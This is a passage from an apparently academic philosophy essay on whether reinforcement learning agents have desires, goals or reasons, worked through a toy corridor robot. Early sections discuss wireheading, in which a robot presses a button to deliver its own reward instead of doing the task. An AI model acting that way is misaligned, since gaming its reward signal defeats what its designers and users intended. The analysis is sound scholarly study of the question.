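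*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that deep RL does not generally produce reward optimizers, which it defines as agents that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Turner bases this claim on the role of reward in training, and suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice trash and pick it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because training never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of button presses.

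Wireheading means getting the reward signal by interfering with its source instead of doing what the designer meant to reward. Turner's argument concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, but the corridor example shows how much depends on what the system tries during training. Suppose cell 2 had a button that ended the episode and sent the robot a reward of 10. A Q-learning robot that pressed it once by chance would raise the value of pressing from 0 to 5, far above anything else in the corridor. It would then press the button whenever it reached cell 2, and the high value would soon spread back to cell 1. A robot that had never pressed the button before engineers froze its values would walk past it to the charger. Both robots would have learned by the same rule, so the rule alone doesn't make a system seek reward.

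Even a robot that presses a button to deliver its own reward may not want reward. If its learned values are frozen and someone then cuts the wire connecting the button to the reward signal, the robot will keep pressing, so we could equally say that it wants to press the button.

One of the two obvious arguments on the other side appeals to convergence theorems, which guarantee that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that if these theorems applied to people, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would force everyone to travel there and take it. The guarantee requires the learner to try everything, and an agent in the real world that did this would soon die. This reply is convincing for large and dangerous environments, but a four-cell corridor is small and safe, and a robot that explores it thoroughly will find the button.

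The other argument is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it should favour systems that want reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably went along with reward. If the only rewarded place in training is also the only red one, training that selects for getting reward also selects for reaching red things. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that care about it. I think this answer succeeds, but it also weakens the case for more flattering descriptions of what the robot wants, because success in training cannot show that it wants to reach the charger any more than it can show that it wants reward.

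Turner grants that some systems could want reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses by calculating which actions will bring the most reward, would in his view maximise reward and wirehead. A commenter on the forum post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* says the same of programs that search ahead through possible moves, such as AlphaGo. Such systems use predicted reward to choose their actions, which they can do because they plan with a model. Turner also concedes that some people care about reward for its own sake. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

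### What the reward hypothesis would establish

The reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be expressed as maximising reward. As we saw, even if this is true, it doesn't show that a trained system contains a goal. The hypothesis itself is also open to question. Abel and colleagues describe an analysis by Bowling and others of the conditions under which it is true. The analysis treats a goal as a ranking of possible outcomes. A reward function captures the goal if ranking agents by their expected return gives the same order as ranking them by the outcomes they bring about. Such a function exists if and only if the ranking of outcomes satisfies the four axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed for rational choice under risk, and a fifth about time.

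Some goals that people seem to have violate these axioms. The completeness axiom requires a ranking, or a tie, between any two outcomes, but someone may be unable to compare happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with breakfast. Another axiom requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A. The economist Maurice Allais described choices that break this rule. Many people would take a guaranteed million over a gamble that will probably pay more but might pay nothing. When both options will most likely pay nothing, the same people choose the one with the larger prize. They seem to care about certainty itself, which the reward hypothesis cannot accommodate. Abel and colleagues also cite a proof by Skalse and Abate that rewards of the usual kind cannot capture risk-sensitive goals or goals that involve several criteria.

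The critics claim that engineers cannot specify some goals with a single reward. Even if they are wrong, we still don't know what a trained robot wants. Suppose we multiply both rewards in the corridor by 10. The robot will learn values of 8.1 and 3 instead of 0.81 and 0.3, but make exactly the same moves. The two reward functions express the same goal equally well, and it would be strange to conclude that a robot trained on the larger rewards wants the charger ten times as much.

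### Desire as what drives learning

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, Timothy Schroeder's theory is that an organism desires p if it uses representations of p to drive reward-based learning. For example, a thirsty dog wants water, and water is a reward for the dog because representing itself as drinking sets off a learning signal in its brain. Acting to get water and enjoying it are normal effects of the desire, not parts of it. Schroeder developed the theory from Dretske's view that desires determine which states of affairs drive reward-based learning.

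In the Brown University thesis *Can machines have desires?*, Tan defends the theory and applies it to RL. To show that rewards need not be pleasant, Tan describes an experiment by Lamb and colleagues in which people with heroin addiction would press a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes for a dose of morphine they rated as worthless, but not for saline.

Tan uses Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers to show that rewards need not strengthen behaviour. These imaginary creatures cannot move, but sunshine delights them and storms sadden them. Nothing in the story gives them a learning signal, so if they want sunshine, they may be a counterexample to Schroeder's theory too.

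Tan's machine is an actor-critic program playing CartPole, a game in which a cart moves back and forth on a track to keep a hinged pole from falling. The part called the critic estimates how much reward to expect from each move, and the part called the actor uses these estimates to set the probability of each move. The program then subtracts the expected reward from the reward it actually got, and corrects the estimate by some proportion of the difference. (Tan's simplified error leaves out the value of later states, which the Q-learning rule includes.)

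Schroeder's theory requires representations, so Tan uses Nicholas Shea's account of what gives an internal state its content. Shea requires that a system reliably produce some outcome in varying conditions, that a process such as learning explain this reliability, and that the system exploit correlations between its internal states and the world. The trained program keeps the pole up whichever way it tips because it learned from feedback on earlier attempts. Its corrections help only because the error tracks the gap between actual and expected reward. Tan concludes that the program represents rewards as rewards, and so can plausibly have desires if Schroeder is right.

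It remains unclear what the program is supposed to desire. Schroeder's definition requires a representation of some condition p, such as the pole's being upright, that drives the learning. In CartPole, the simulated environment normally checks whether the pole is still up and passes the program a finished number, which does not represent the pole. In a passage that Haas quotes, Juechems and Summerfield point out that nobody awards an animal points for its actions, so it has to work out the value of an apple from sensations such as its taste.

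Suppose we move the detector from the wall into the corridor robot, so that recognising the charger and generating the reward of 1 both happen inside the robot. A representation of being at the charger now drives the learning, so on Schroeder's theory the robot desires to be there. Yet it learns the same values and makes the same moves as before. It seems odd that moving a detector could give the robot a desire, although a defender of the theory could say that the robot and the wall detector together had the desire all along.

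The theory also has trouble with systems whose weights no longer change. Tan identifies treating something as a reward with producing a learning signal, whether or not any learning follows. So a program that kept calculating its errors might keep its desires after its weights were fixed. But engineers may remove the critic and the reward once training is over. On this theory, the program would then have no desire to balance the pole, even though it balanced it as well as ever. We saw why that is hard to accept in the case of the amnesiac who wants lunch.

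The brain's reward system tracks both the reward it is receiving and the reward it expects. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with how the system treats things when it receives them, whereas Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, identifies desires with the system's expectations. In Pober's example, Marge has never eaten frog legs and is disgusted by the idea, but she tries them out of politeness and loves them. On the original theory, Marge apparently desired frog legs before she tasted them, since her reward system was already set up to treat them as a reward. On the revised theory, she came to desire them when she came to expect them to be rewarding.

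Before its first walk, the robot with the built-in detector is in Marge's position. It would treat the charger as a reward, but all its values are 0. The original theory implies that it already desires the charger, while the revised theory implies it doesn't yet. I find the revised theory's implication more plausible, because a robot with no expectations about the charger has nothing that would lead it there. The revised theory also implies that the frozen robot keeps its desires, since its learned expectations still guide it.

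The two versions also give different accounts of desire in people. According to Pober, the reward systems of people with addictions persistently overestimate how rewarding the drug will be. Pober considers this prediction to be the desire, while Arpaly and Schroeder consider it a faulty prediction and not a desire.

A more basic objection applies to both versions. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* objects that he conflates two senses of "reward". In the ordinary sense, a reward is something people deserve or have knowingly worked for, while in learning theory it is whatever produces reinforcement. One of Tan's examples shows how easily the two senses can be confused. Yuko buys her girlfriend tickets to hike the Inca trail, but they are no reward, because her girlfriend hates heat and humidity. This suggests that rewarding people, in the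 ordinary sense, means giving them what they want, but it doesn't follow that the number in CartPole has anything to do with wanting. Schroeder's theory doesn't depend on the word alone, since he has evidence from neuroscience that a single brain system underlies action, pleasure and learning. But that evidence concerns brains, so the argument for machines needs support beyond the shared term.

### Reward as evidence

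These disagreements reflect a conflict that de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, calls the puzzle of reward. In standard RL, reward is both the teaching signal that corrects the agent's values and the quantity whose expected total the agent is supposed to maximise. He doubts that any one thing plays both roles in people. A teaching signal should be simple enough to be innate, like our responses to sugar and injury, but people also aim at complex things like proving a theorem or raising happy children.

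He rejects two simpler solutions. The first, nativism, identifies reward with the innate signals. On this view, love and science matter only as ways to get more of these signals, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces them. Yet people regard compulsive doomscrolling as a problem and can resist it when they think about it. The second, which he attributes to Juechems and Summerfield among others, identifies reward with achieving the goals one has acquired. This explains why the mathematician cares about her theorem, but not how she acquired that goal. Learning new goals requires a target, and this solution defines the target in terms of goals already acquired.

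De Font-Reaulx's own proposal, based on a comparison with vision, is that reward signals are evidence about what he calls basic value. The brain uses signals from the retina to work out how far away an object is, but the resulting perception is about the distance, not the retina. Similarly, the pleasant taste of a donut is evidence that eating it is good in some basic respect, and the mind tries to estimate how good. This evidence can mislead, and other information can outweigh it. Someone who wants the donut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, even though she has received no new reward.

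He also gives a mathematical version, in which a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value of each step and the agent receives a signal that depends on θ. Ordinary temporal-difference learning can still arrive at the correct values if the signal is correct on average. For example, suppose reaching the charger has a basic value of 1, but the robot's sensor registers 0 half the time and 2 the other half. Every signal is wrong, but the value of going right from cell 3 will still settle at 1 if the learning rate shrinks suitably. The method fails if the signal is consistently wrong in one direction, as when the basic value lies in healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar.

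This may be a good account of people, but it does not give the corridor robot a target beyond its reward. The robot would store the same numbers whether its reward was the target or only evidence about the target. It also has no equivalent of reading the calorie count, because its values change only in response to r and to its other values. The proposal would apply only to a machine that represents rival hypotheses about what is valuable and treats rewards as evidence for or against them. De Font-Reaulx notes that formal models along these lines exist, including work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward channels.

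He claims that a rational agent of this sort would not wirehead, since pressing the button would mean deliberately giving itself misleading evidence. That seems right if the agent has information about where the signal comes from and can discount it. The Q-learning robot has no information about the source of its reward, so a signal of 10 from the button raises the value of pressing it in the same way that a signal of 10 from the charger raises the value of charging.

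It is also hard to say what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx denies that he is committed to objective values. He defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness, and says we could fully explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing in the world were holy. But then it is unclear what Kurt's reward signals are evidence of. A retinal signal can mislead us about a distance because there is a real distance to get wrong. The mathematical version likewise assumes a true value of θ for the estimates to approach. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything in the world makes value representations accurate, and until that is settled, we can't say what would make a reward signal misleading.

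### Predictions that guide choice

If the robot has motives, its learned values are better candidates than its reward. They guide what it does. If we turn learning off and replace the 0.81 for going right from cell 1 with 0.2, the robot will leave by the door. The stored value also works together with information about the robot's current cell. On these two of the checklist's five marks, the stored value does as well as a target would.

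With learning on, the same intervention has only a temporary effect. The robot leaves by the door until a random move takes it right. That one step raises the value back to about 0.5, and the robot starts visiting the charger again. Experience has corrected the value, as it would correct a belief. If we instead overwrote the target in a robot that had a target register, nothing the robot found on its way would restore the old target. Learned values therefore fail the test of direction of fit, because when they don't match the world, they change to match it. They are also still not about any condition that could be satisfied, since the 0.81 stays in place when the robot reaches the charger and nothing else would count as satisfying it.

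This doesn't quite show that learned values are only beliefs, because many ordinary desires also respond to evidence. Someone who wants to go to the corner shop for butter will stop wanting to go when she hears that the shop has run out. Philosophers call such desires instrumental, and decision theorists routinely represent the strength of a preference for an option by its expected utility. The robot's value for going right from cell 2 looks rather like this, since it depends entirely on what going right is expected to lead to. But the shopper still wants butter after she learns that the shop has none, and the robot has no corresponding desire. Its chain of values ends in a reward that it may never receive again after training. De Font-Reaulx would reject this contrast, since he thinks that all motivational states track expected basic value and that none is purely instrumental or purely terminal.

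We could instead treat the robot's values as beliefs about future reward and locate its desire in the rule of taking the action with the highest value. If we reversed the rule, so that the robot took the action with the lowest value, it would now leave cell 1 by the door, even though the numbers in its table hadn't changed. On this view, the numbers describe what would happen, and the rule determines what the robot does about it. The robot would then have just one desire, for reward, and every Q-learning system would have the same one.

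I doubt that the rule is a desire, though. A person who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, will conclude that the match is off. She follows a rule of inference, but the rule is not another of her beliefs. If it were, she would need a further rule to apply it. Similarly, the robot's rule for choosing may just be the way its values lead to action. The reversed robot's values would then play a different role, and it would be wrong to say that it has the same beliefs but the opposite desire.

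The remaining possibility is that learned values are both belief-like and desire-like, as Millikan's hen call is. Tan reports that Shea has proposed a similar double reading of the prediction error. The sign of the error indicates whether the reward was higher or lower than expected, so it can be accurate or inaccurate. The size of the error directs a corresponding adjustment to the stored value. The error therefore has both kinds of content, but it directs a change inside the system, not anything involving the charger. An action value is closer to a motive, because it leads to a move in the corridor.

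The robot's value is an estimate of how much reward will follow from an action, and the robot need not believe that reward is good. An argument by David Lewis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, therefore does not rule out this kind of state. Lewis showed that, within standard decision theory, equating being motivated to bring something about with believing it to be good leads to inconsistencies, because rational agents revise the motivation and the belief differently.

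Butlin asks which states of AI systems might be pleasant or unpleasant experiences if the systems were conscious. He thinks the action values that a deep Q-network outputs are a poor fit and "more like feelings of motivation". He argues that an experience such as pain is an evaluation that feeds into further thought about what to do, whereas the network's outputs come at the end of the evaluation, when only the selection of an action remains. If we leave consciousness aside, his comparison supports the view that an action value functions more like an inclination to do something, such as the pull towards the fridge, than like a desire that things be a certain way.

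In the post *Pleasure and Desire*, Peter Carruthers draws a related distinction in people between affective desires, which involve pleasure or displeasure, and goal states. He complains that many philosophers confuse the two. If he is right, a learned value could resemble an affective desire, minus the pleasure, without being a goal.

Sripada thinks human motivation may itself be built from learned values. He finds it plausible that people are RL agents whose stored predictions of future reward steer their choices about money, movement, attention and morals. He allows that people come to care about things evolution did not prepare them for. For example, a boy who watches the Detroit Lions with his father enjoys the company and the athletic display, becomes attached to the team, and from then on finds its victories rewarding in themselves. On this account, deliberation and self-control also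 arise from RL.

If Sripada is right, human motives would also be built from predictions, so it would be hard to deny that learned values are motivational merely because they are predictions. But he locates what an agent seeks for its own sake in its reward function, which he calls the agent's "North Star". A football fan's reward function is part of the brain and operates for life, whereas the corridor robot's is a line in the engineer's training program, and the robot works without it after training. So even if human desires are built from learned values, the robot's values could lack something that the human ones have.

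### Policies without values

Some RL systems don't estimate values at all. REINFORCE, one of the methods that Turner's argument covers, adjusts the policy directly. A version for the corridor robot might store a single number h for cell 1 and go right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). At the end of each run, it changes h according to the return G that followed the move it made from cell 1:

- After going right, h becomes h + αG(1 − p).
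- After going left, h becomes h − αGp.

If h starts at 0, the robot is equally likely to go either way. With α = 0.5, if the robot walks directly to the charger on its first run, the return of 0.81 raises h to about 0.20 and the probability of going right to about 55%. If it leaves by the door on that run instead, the return of 0.3 lowers that probability to about 48%. Both rewards strengthen whatever the robot just did, but the charger's reward strengthens it more, so over many runs the robot will tend to go right.

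The number h keeps growing as long as going right leads to reward. It doesn't settle near a correct figure, as the learned value does near 0.81, so it isn't a prediction and nothing about it is belief-like. It also carries no information about the return, which was the learned value's only content, so h is just a disposition to go right in cell 1.

Whether that is enough for a motive depends on the theory of desire. It is enough on the simplest action-based theory, on which Quinn's radio man also has a desire. Tan gives the more ordinary example of Phong, who has a stable disposition to leave the fridge door open when he is hungry, and is annoyed when he finds that the milk has gone off. Butlin's similar example of a mere response is someone who turns left at a certain junction because of past conditioning, without evaluating anything. The robot in cell 1 seems to be in much the same condition,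 though it has only the habit, while Phong also has desires that his habit frustrates.

Many systems fall between these cases. PPO, another method that Turner mentions, usually trains a critic alongside the policy, because value estimates make the updates less erratic. Engineers can discard the critic when they deploy the policy, so a system may depend on value estimates throughout training but have none after deployment. A policy network for a harder task than the corridor also contains far more than one number per situation. It may have learned to represent things in its environment that help it choose, including where it is heading. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out, because they cannot tell from the training method or the absence of a value estimate.

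## Represented goals and planning

Nothing in the Q-learning robot's table represents being at the charger. Two widely used designs suit the argument better. In goal-conditioned RL, the system receives both its observations and a description of the situation it should reach. In model-based RL, the system keeps a record of which outcomes follow from which actions and searches it before acting.

### A goal as an input

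An ordinary policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of action a in environment state s. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also takes a goal g as input. Its value estimates depend on the goal too, so Q(s, a, g) is the expected return from taking action a in state s when the goal is g. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues showed how to train these estimates, which they called universal value functions.

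*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) treats a goal as a condition that each environment state either meets or does not. The condition can cover the whole state or only part of it, such as how far to the right an object lies. After each move, the system gets a reward of 0 if the condition holds and −1 if it does not. The goal stays the same for the whole episode.

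Suppose someone locks the corridor's door and trains the robot in this way, with no discounting. The value of a move is then 0 if it reaches the goal at once, −1 if the robot needs one more move after it, and so on. The values for a robot in cell 2 are as follows.

| Goal entered | Value of going left | Value of going right | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell 4 | −3 | −1 | right |
| cell 3 | −2 | 0 | right |
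| cell 1 | 0 | −2 | left |

The robot's position and weights are the same in every row. Changing only "cell 4" to "cell 1" makes the robot turn round. Like the target in the robot with two registers, g represents a condition of the corridor, stays the same while the robot is elsewhere, and works together with a separate input, s, that represents the robot's position.

This design also separates two functions that learned values combined in the old robot, where 0.81 both estimated a return and determined the move. Here the values hold conditional information, such as that going right reaches cell 4 sooner if cell 4 is the goal. By itself, this information doesn't give the robot a reason to go right, just as knowing which train to Leeds is fastest doesn't give someone a reason to go there.

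Training a system like this is harder than describing it. A robot that never reaches its goal gets −1 after every move and learns almost nothing from the attempt. Hindsight experience replay, the method that Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced, makes use of such failures. In the corridor it would go like this:

1. The robot starts in cell 2 with cell 4 as its goal. It moves right to cell 3, left to cell 2 and left again to cell 1, where time runs out.
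2. The training program stores the three moves with the goal "cell 4" and the rewards −1, −1 and −1.
3. The program notes that the robot ended in cell 1. It stores the same moves a second time with the goal "cell 1", for which the rewards are −1, −1 and 0.
4. The program draws moves from both sets and updates the value estimates with a rule such as Q-learning. From the second set, the robot learns to go left from cell 2 when the goal is cell 1.

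Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to a hockey player who misses the net to the right but could still learn from the shot how to hit a net placed further right. The relabelling does no harm because a goal affects which moves the robot makes but not where those moves lead, so the record of where they led is accurate whatever the robot was trying to do.

They tested the method on a row of switches, each on or off, which the system had to set to a given pattern by flipping one at a time. DQN solved the task only up to 13 switches without hindsight replay, but easily up to 50 with it. They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach and lift a box. In each task the goal was the desired position of the object, and the trained policies worked on a physical arm. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) uses goals that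 are closer to propositions, and two of its three versions of the method use the goal's internal structure to choose the substitute goal.

### Searching through a model

R-Max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, takes no goal as input and chooses moves by searching its tables of where each move leads and what reward it earns. Until it has tried a move often enough, it treats that move as leading to the highest reward the environment could offer, hence the name. A robot running R-Max therefore rates an untried door at least as highly as a charger it already knows, and it tries the door.

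Once the tables are complete, a robot in cell 1 that looks three steps ahead compares the possible sequences of moves. Leaving by the door is worth 0.3, and going right three times is worth 0.81. Going right, returning to cell 1 and then leaving by the door is worth about 0.24, because the 0.3 arrives two steps later. The remaining sequences are worth nothing. The best sequence begins with a move to the right, so the robot makes that move, discards the rest of the plan and searches again from cell 2.

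*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, proposes that planning consists of this kind of simulation, in which an agent uses a model of the environment to predict the outcomes of future decisions. The proposal conflicts with the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, in which a person first forms an intention, which settles what to do, and only then works out how to do it. R-Max doesn't choose a destination before working out a route, because it compares destinations and routes in one calculation.

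A robot without intentions can still look committed. If it starts halfway between two equally good chargers, it has to break the tie somehow, but after one step to the left, the left charger is closer and every later search selects it. A person's intention usually survives small changes in the balance of reasons, whereas nothing in R-Max would keep the robot on course if the other charger became slightly better. If R-Max has a motivational state, it is more likely to be the entry that marks cell 4 as worth 1 than any plan for getting there.

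### Outcomes that lose their value

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to test whether an animal acts in order to get a particular outcome. They make the outcome less desirable while the animal cannot act to get it, then see whether the animal still performs the action that used to produce it.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported the classic outcome devaluation experiment in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and got another kind free. With no lever available, the researchers then injected some rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they ate the earned pellets, and others after they ate the free ones. When the lever came back, the rats that had developed an aversion to the earned pellets pressed it less than the others did.

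The lever delivered no pellets during this test, so the rats could not learn to press less by tasting a pellet they now found disgusting. The difference between the groups therefore had to come from what the rats had already learned, which was something like the information that pressing brings this pellet, together with a new aversion to the pellet. The following year, Adams found that rats that had earned 100 pellets before the injections cut back their pressing, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing much as before, apparently because long practice had turned the action into a habit.

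In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan used the two kinds of RL to explain this pattern. They proposed that the brain has one system that searches a model and another that stores values, and that the system with the less uncertain estimate controls the action. Early in training, search makes better use of limited experience because it can immediately apply a single fact about the pellet to every plan that involves it, whereas stored values need many repetitions to become reliable. Later in training, the stored values are reliable but a long search still accumulates errors, so the system that stores values takes control and the animal stops responding to devaluation.

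The test is easy to run in the corridor. Someone carries the robot to cell 4, where the charger is dead and the robot gets a reward of 0, and then puts it back in cell 1.

The planner's entry for arriving in cell 4 is now 0. R-Max as published stops revising an entry after enough experience, so the robot needs a version that replaces the entry with its latest reading. When the planner searches, walking to the charger brings 0, leaving by the door still brings 0.3, and going right and then turning back brings only 0.24. The planner therefore turns left at once, even though none of its earlier moves in the corridor ended at a dead charger.

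The model-free robot still assigns a value of 0.81 to going right from cell 1, so it goes right. Its visit to cell 4 didn't include a move from cell 1, so its learning rule didn't update that value. If it continues to learn, its first walk to the dead charger will lower only the value of the last step. Further walks will lower the values of earlier steps one move at a time back to cell 1, in the same order that the robot first learned them.

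A system can pass the devaluation test without any search, although this example seems to support the usual pairing of model-based systems with goals and model-free ones with habits, which the forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* draws from the field's standard textbook. In 1993 Dayan described the successor representation, which stores how often the system expects to visit each state, discounted for delay, separately from what each state is worth. For cell 1, the robot would store 0.81 expected visits to cell 4 and multiply that by cell 4's worth, 1, to get the value of going right. When cell 4 turns out to be worth 0, the product is 0 and the robot leaves by the door.

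To tell this robot from a planner, an experimenter has to change the route instead of the outcome. Suppose the experimenter builds a wall between cells 3 and 4 and shows it to both robots from cell 3 before returning them to cell 1. The planner finds no way through and leaves by the door. The other robot still stores 0.81 visits to cell 4, so it sets off towards the wall. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* therefore counts sensitivity to transitions as well as to outcomes as evidence of planning.

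An engineer can redirect the successor robot by changing only the worth of cell 4. This suggests that having a motivational state depends mainly on storing an outcome's worth separately from the route to it. Search then seems to be one good way of using such a state, not a condition for having it.

The goal-conditioned robot behaves differently again. If its goal is "cell 4", it will go there whether or not the charger works, because the goal does not include a working charger. The robot therefore seems to fail the devaluation test, but so would a messenger told to wait in room 4, and we would still say that he had a goal. The test detects whether an action depends on how good its outcome currently is, so it can miss a goal that the system holds for no further reason.

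The doubt about learned values also applies to the planner, because one visit to a dead charger corrected its entry for cell 4, as evidence would correct a belief. But rats could be described in a similar way. Later experiments by Bernard Balleine and Dickinson showed that a rat that learned to press a lever for food while hungry may keep pressing when full, unless it has previously eaten that food when full. The rat has to learn from experience what the food is worth to it in that state. If rats nonetheless want food, the planner's entry can't be ruled out as a want just because experience can correct it.

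### Acting for a reason

The planner supports Butlin's claim well that forward search makes possible what may reasonably be called action for reasons. It turned left because its tables recorded that the charger was dead and the door was worth 0.3. These facts about the corridor count in favour of turning left, at least given the robot's rewards. Something in the model-free robot's past caused it to move right, but no present fact about the charger contributed.

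*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) offers some indirect support. It defines agency for a different purpose, but reports that philosophy, psychology, neuroscience and AI all treat model-based deliberation as a hallmark of genuine agency.

One objection draws on *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, in which Butterfill distinguishes actions that an agent performs without awareness of reasons for them from actions that it performs because it is aware of such reasons. A planner's tables contain the facts that favour turning left, but they don't represent those facts *as* favouring it. The planner selects the action valued at 0.3 because that number is the largest. If acting for a reason requires awareness of the reason, forward search isn't enough. Butlin could reply that the planner's actions are of the first kind, and "may reasonably be called" is a cautious phrase. But then the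 model-free robot's actions might also be of that kind, and search would no longer separate agents that act for reasons from those that don't.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that even model-free agents can have intent, although they work in the fast, automatic way psychologists call System 1 and the everyday idea of intent suggests planning and a causal model. People do act intentionally without deliberating, as when a driver brakes for a child. But the driver can usually say why she braked, and she would not have braked for something she recognised as a shadow. The model-free robot is a poor match for her because it walks to a dead charger that it has already visited.

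Another objection is that very simple systems can search. A satellite navigation system searches a map for the shortest route and finds another when a road closes, but few people would say that it has reasons for preferring the ring road. Part of the explanation is that it only gives advice. If it also steered the car, it would closely resemble R-Max, and we would have to either grant reasons to the car or deny them to the robot. In both cases, it seems safe to conclude at least that a state representing an outcome contributes to the action through information about how to achieve that outcome. That is enough for a behaviour-guiding role in step 1 of the argument, whether or not "reason" is the right word.

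### What a capable agent must know

Planners have a model of their environment because engineers built one in. Goal-conditioned policies often come from model-free training, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that sufficiently capable ones must also contain information about which actions lead to which outcomes.

The theorem concerns agents that can pursue sequences of subgoals, and choices between such sequences. In their example, a maintenance robot has to repair a machine or else find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best that any agent could manage. The proof assumes that

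- the environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what follows each action never change;
- the agent observes the state fully, has at least two actions, and always does the same thing given the same goal and history.

Let P be the true probability that some action in some state leads to some next state. From the agent's policy alone, an observer can then calculate an estimate whose error is at most

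√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

In the proof, an observer learns about the agent's environment by offering it choices. Suppose the corridor has a slippery patch, so that moving right from cell 2 succeeds with probability 0.7, and the robot can always return and try again. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways, by making ten attempts of which at most r succeed or ten of which more than r succeed. The robot's first move shows which alternative it has chosen, left for the first and right for the second. A good agent bets on more than two successes when r is 2, and on at most nine when r is 9. The observer raises r until the robot switches, which for the best possible agent happens at 7. The observer can therefore learn from the robot's choices alone that the probability is about 0.7.

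The bound tightens slowly as depth increases. For P = 0.7 and a failure rate of 10%, the error can be as large as 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues construct one that is optimal at such goals and whose policy gives no information about the probabilities. Such an agent can choose the action most likely to succeed without knowing how likely it is to succeed.

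They also tried the method on agents that break the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they observe only partly. Random choice makes the recovered model less accurate, but it does not let an agent avoid learning about its environment.

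This bears only on the belief side of the argument, because the observer starts with the agent's goal and policy and works out its model of the environment. Inferring goals from behaviour is a different problem, and Richens and colleagues note that the usual methods for it require knowing how the environment works. An observer who knew neither the robot's goal nor its model could not tell whether the robot wanted the charger or dreaded it.

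The theorem also establishes less about beliefs than its title may suggest. Richens and colleagues say it proves that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem would apply even to a gigantic table listing the right move for every goal and history. Someone could extract the 0.7 from that table, but no single entry would represent how slippery the floor is. Similarly, a shopper's choices at every possible price would reveal exactly how much money is in her purse, but only her internal workings could show whether she had counted it or had a separate habit for each price.

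### Goals that divide up the world

So far the goal and the description of the environment have been separate parts. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) proposes that in animals and people the two arise together. It defines a goal as a ranking of possible sequences of observations and actions (strictly, of probability distributions over such sequences). Sequences ranked equally belong to the same "telic state", from the Greek word for an end, so the goal determines the division into telic states.

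*Goals and the Structure of Experience* uses the example of a walk to the park. Someone who only wants to get there can treat all the routes as equivalent. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes divide into those that pass the café and those that don't. The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we class different objects as cups because they all serve to quench our thirst, not because they were already alike.

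Amir and colleagues apply the framework to rats that smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. The wells differed in how much liquid they gave and how soon. The researchers modelled each rat's goal as a weighted mixture of preferences for larger amounts, shorter delays and the right-hand side, and found the weights that best matched its choices. Amount and delay had more weight in the rats' goals than in goals fitted to random choices. Reaction times also varied with the estimated telic state in the one rat whose timing they display. These results show that the framework can describe the rats, but they are weak evidence that rats divide the world into telic states, because any animal that learns from reward would differ from random choice on the same measures.

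Planning poses another difficulty, because an agent has to distinguish between means that its goal ranks equally. If two streets lead equally well to the park, a walker might merge them into a single state, but then she couldn't switch to the other when one floods. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* seems to allow for this, since it assumes that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment and sets aside how the agent acquired it. But then part of the agent's description of its environment doesn't come from its goal. The objection still leaves room for the weaker claim that goals influence what goes into a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes this point about engineering, where a model has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose, not every detail of reality.

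Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, reaches a related conclusion through a different argument, using the example of Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Her feelings, words and choices are now secular, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she still divides her days at sunset. Aronowitz argues that Masha still values something about her former life, because these divisions affect what she does. Asking "meat or dairy?" may lead to a different meal than asking "spicy or not?".

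Masha is a difficult case for telic states, at least if they are supposed to follow a person's current goals, because she still divides up the world in ways that came from goals she no longer has. Both views still challenge the idea that one state describes the world and another directs action. If they are right about people, then requiring a motivational state to work with a *separate* representation of how things are would exclude much of human motivation. The goal-conditioned robot meets this requirement easily because its engineers gave it two inputs, but that does not show that it is better at wanting things than Masha is.

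### Whose goal it is

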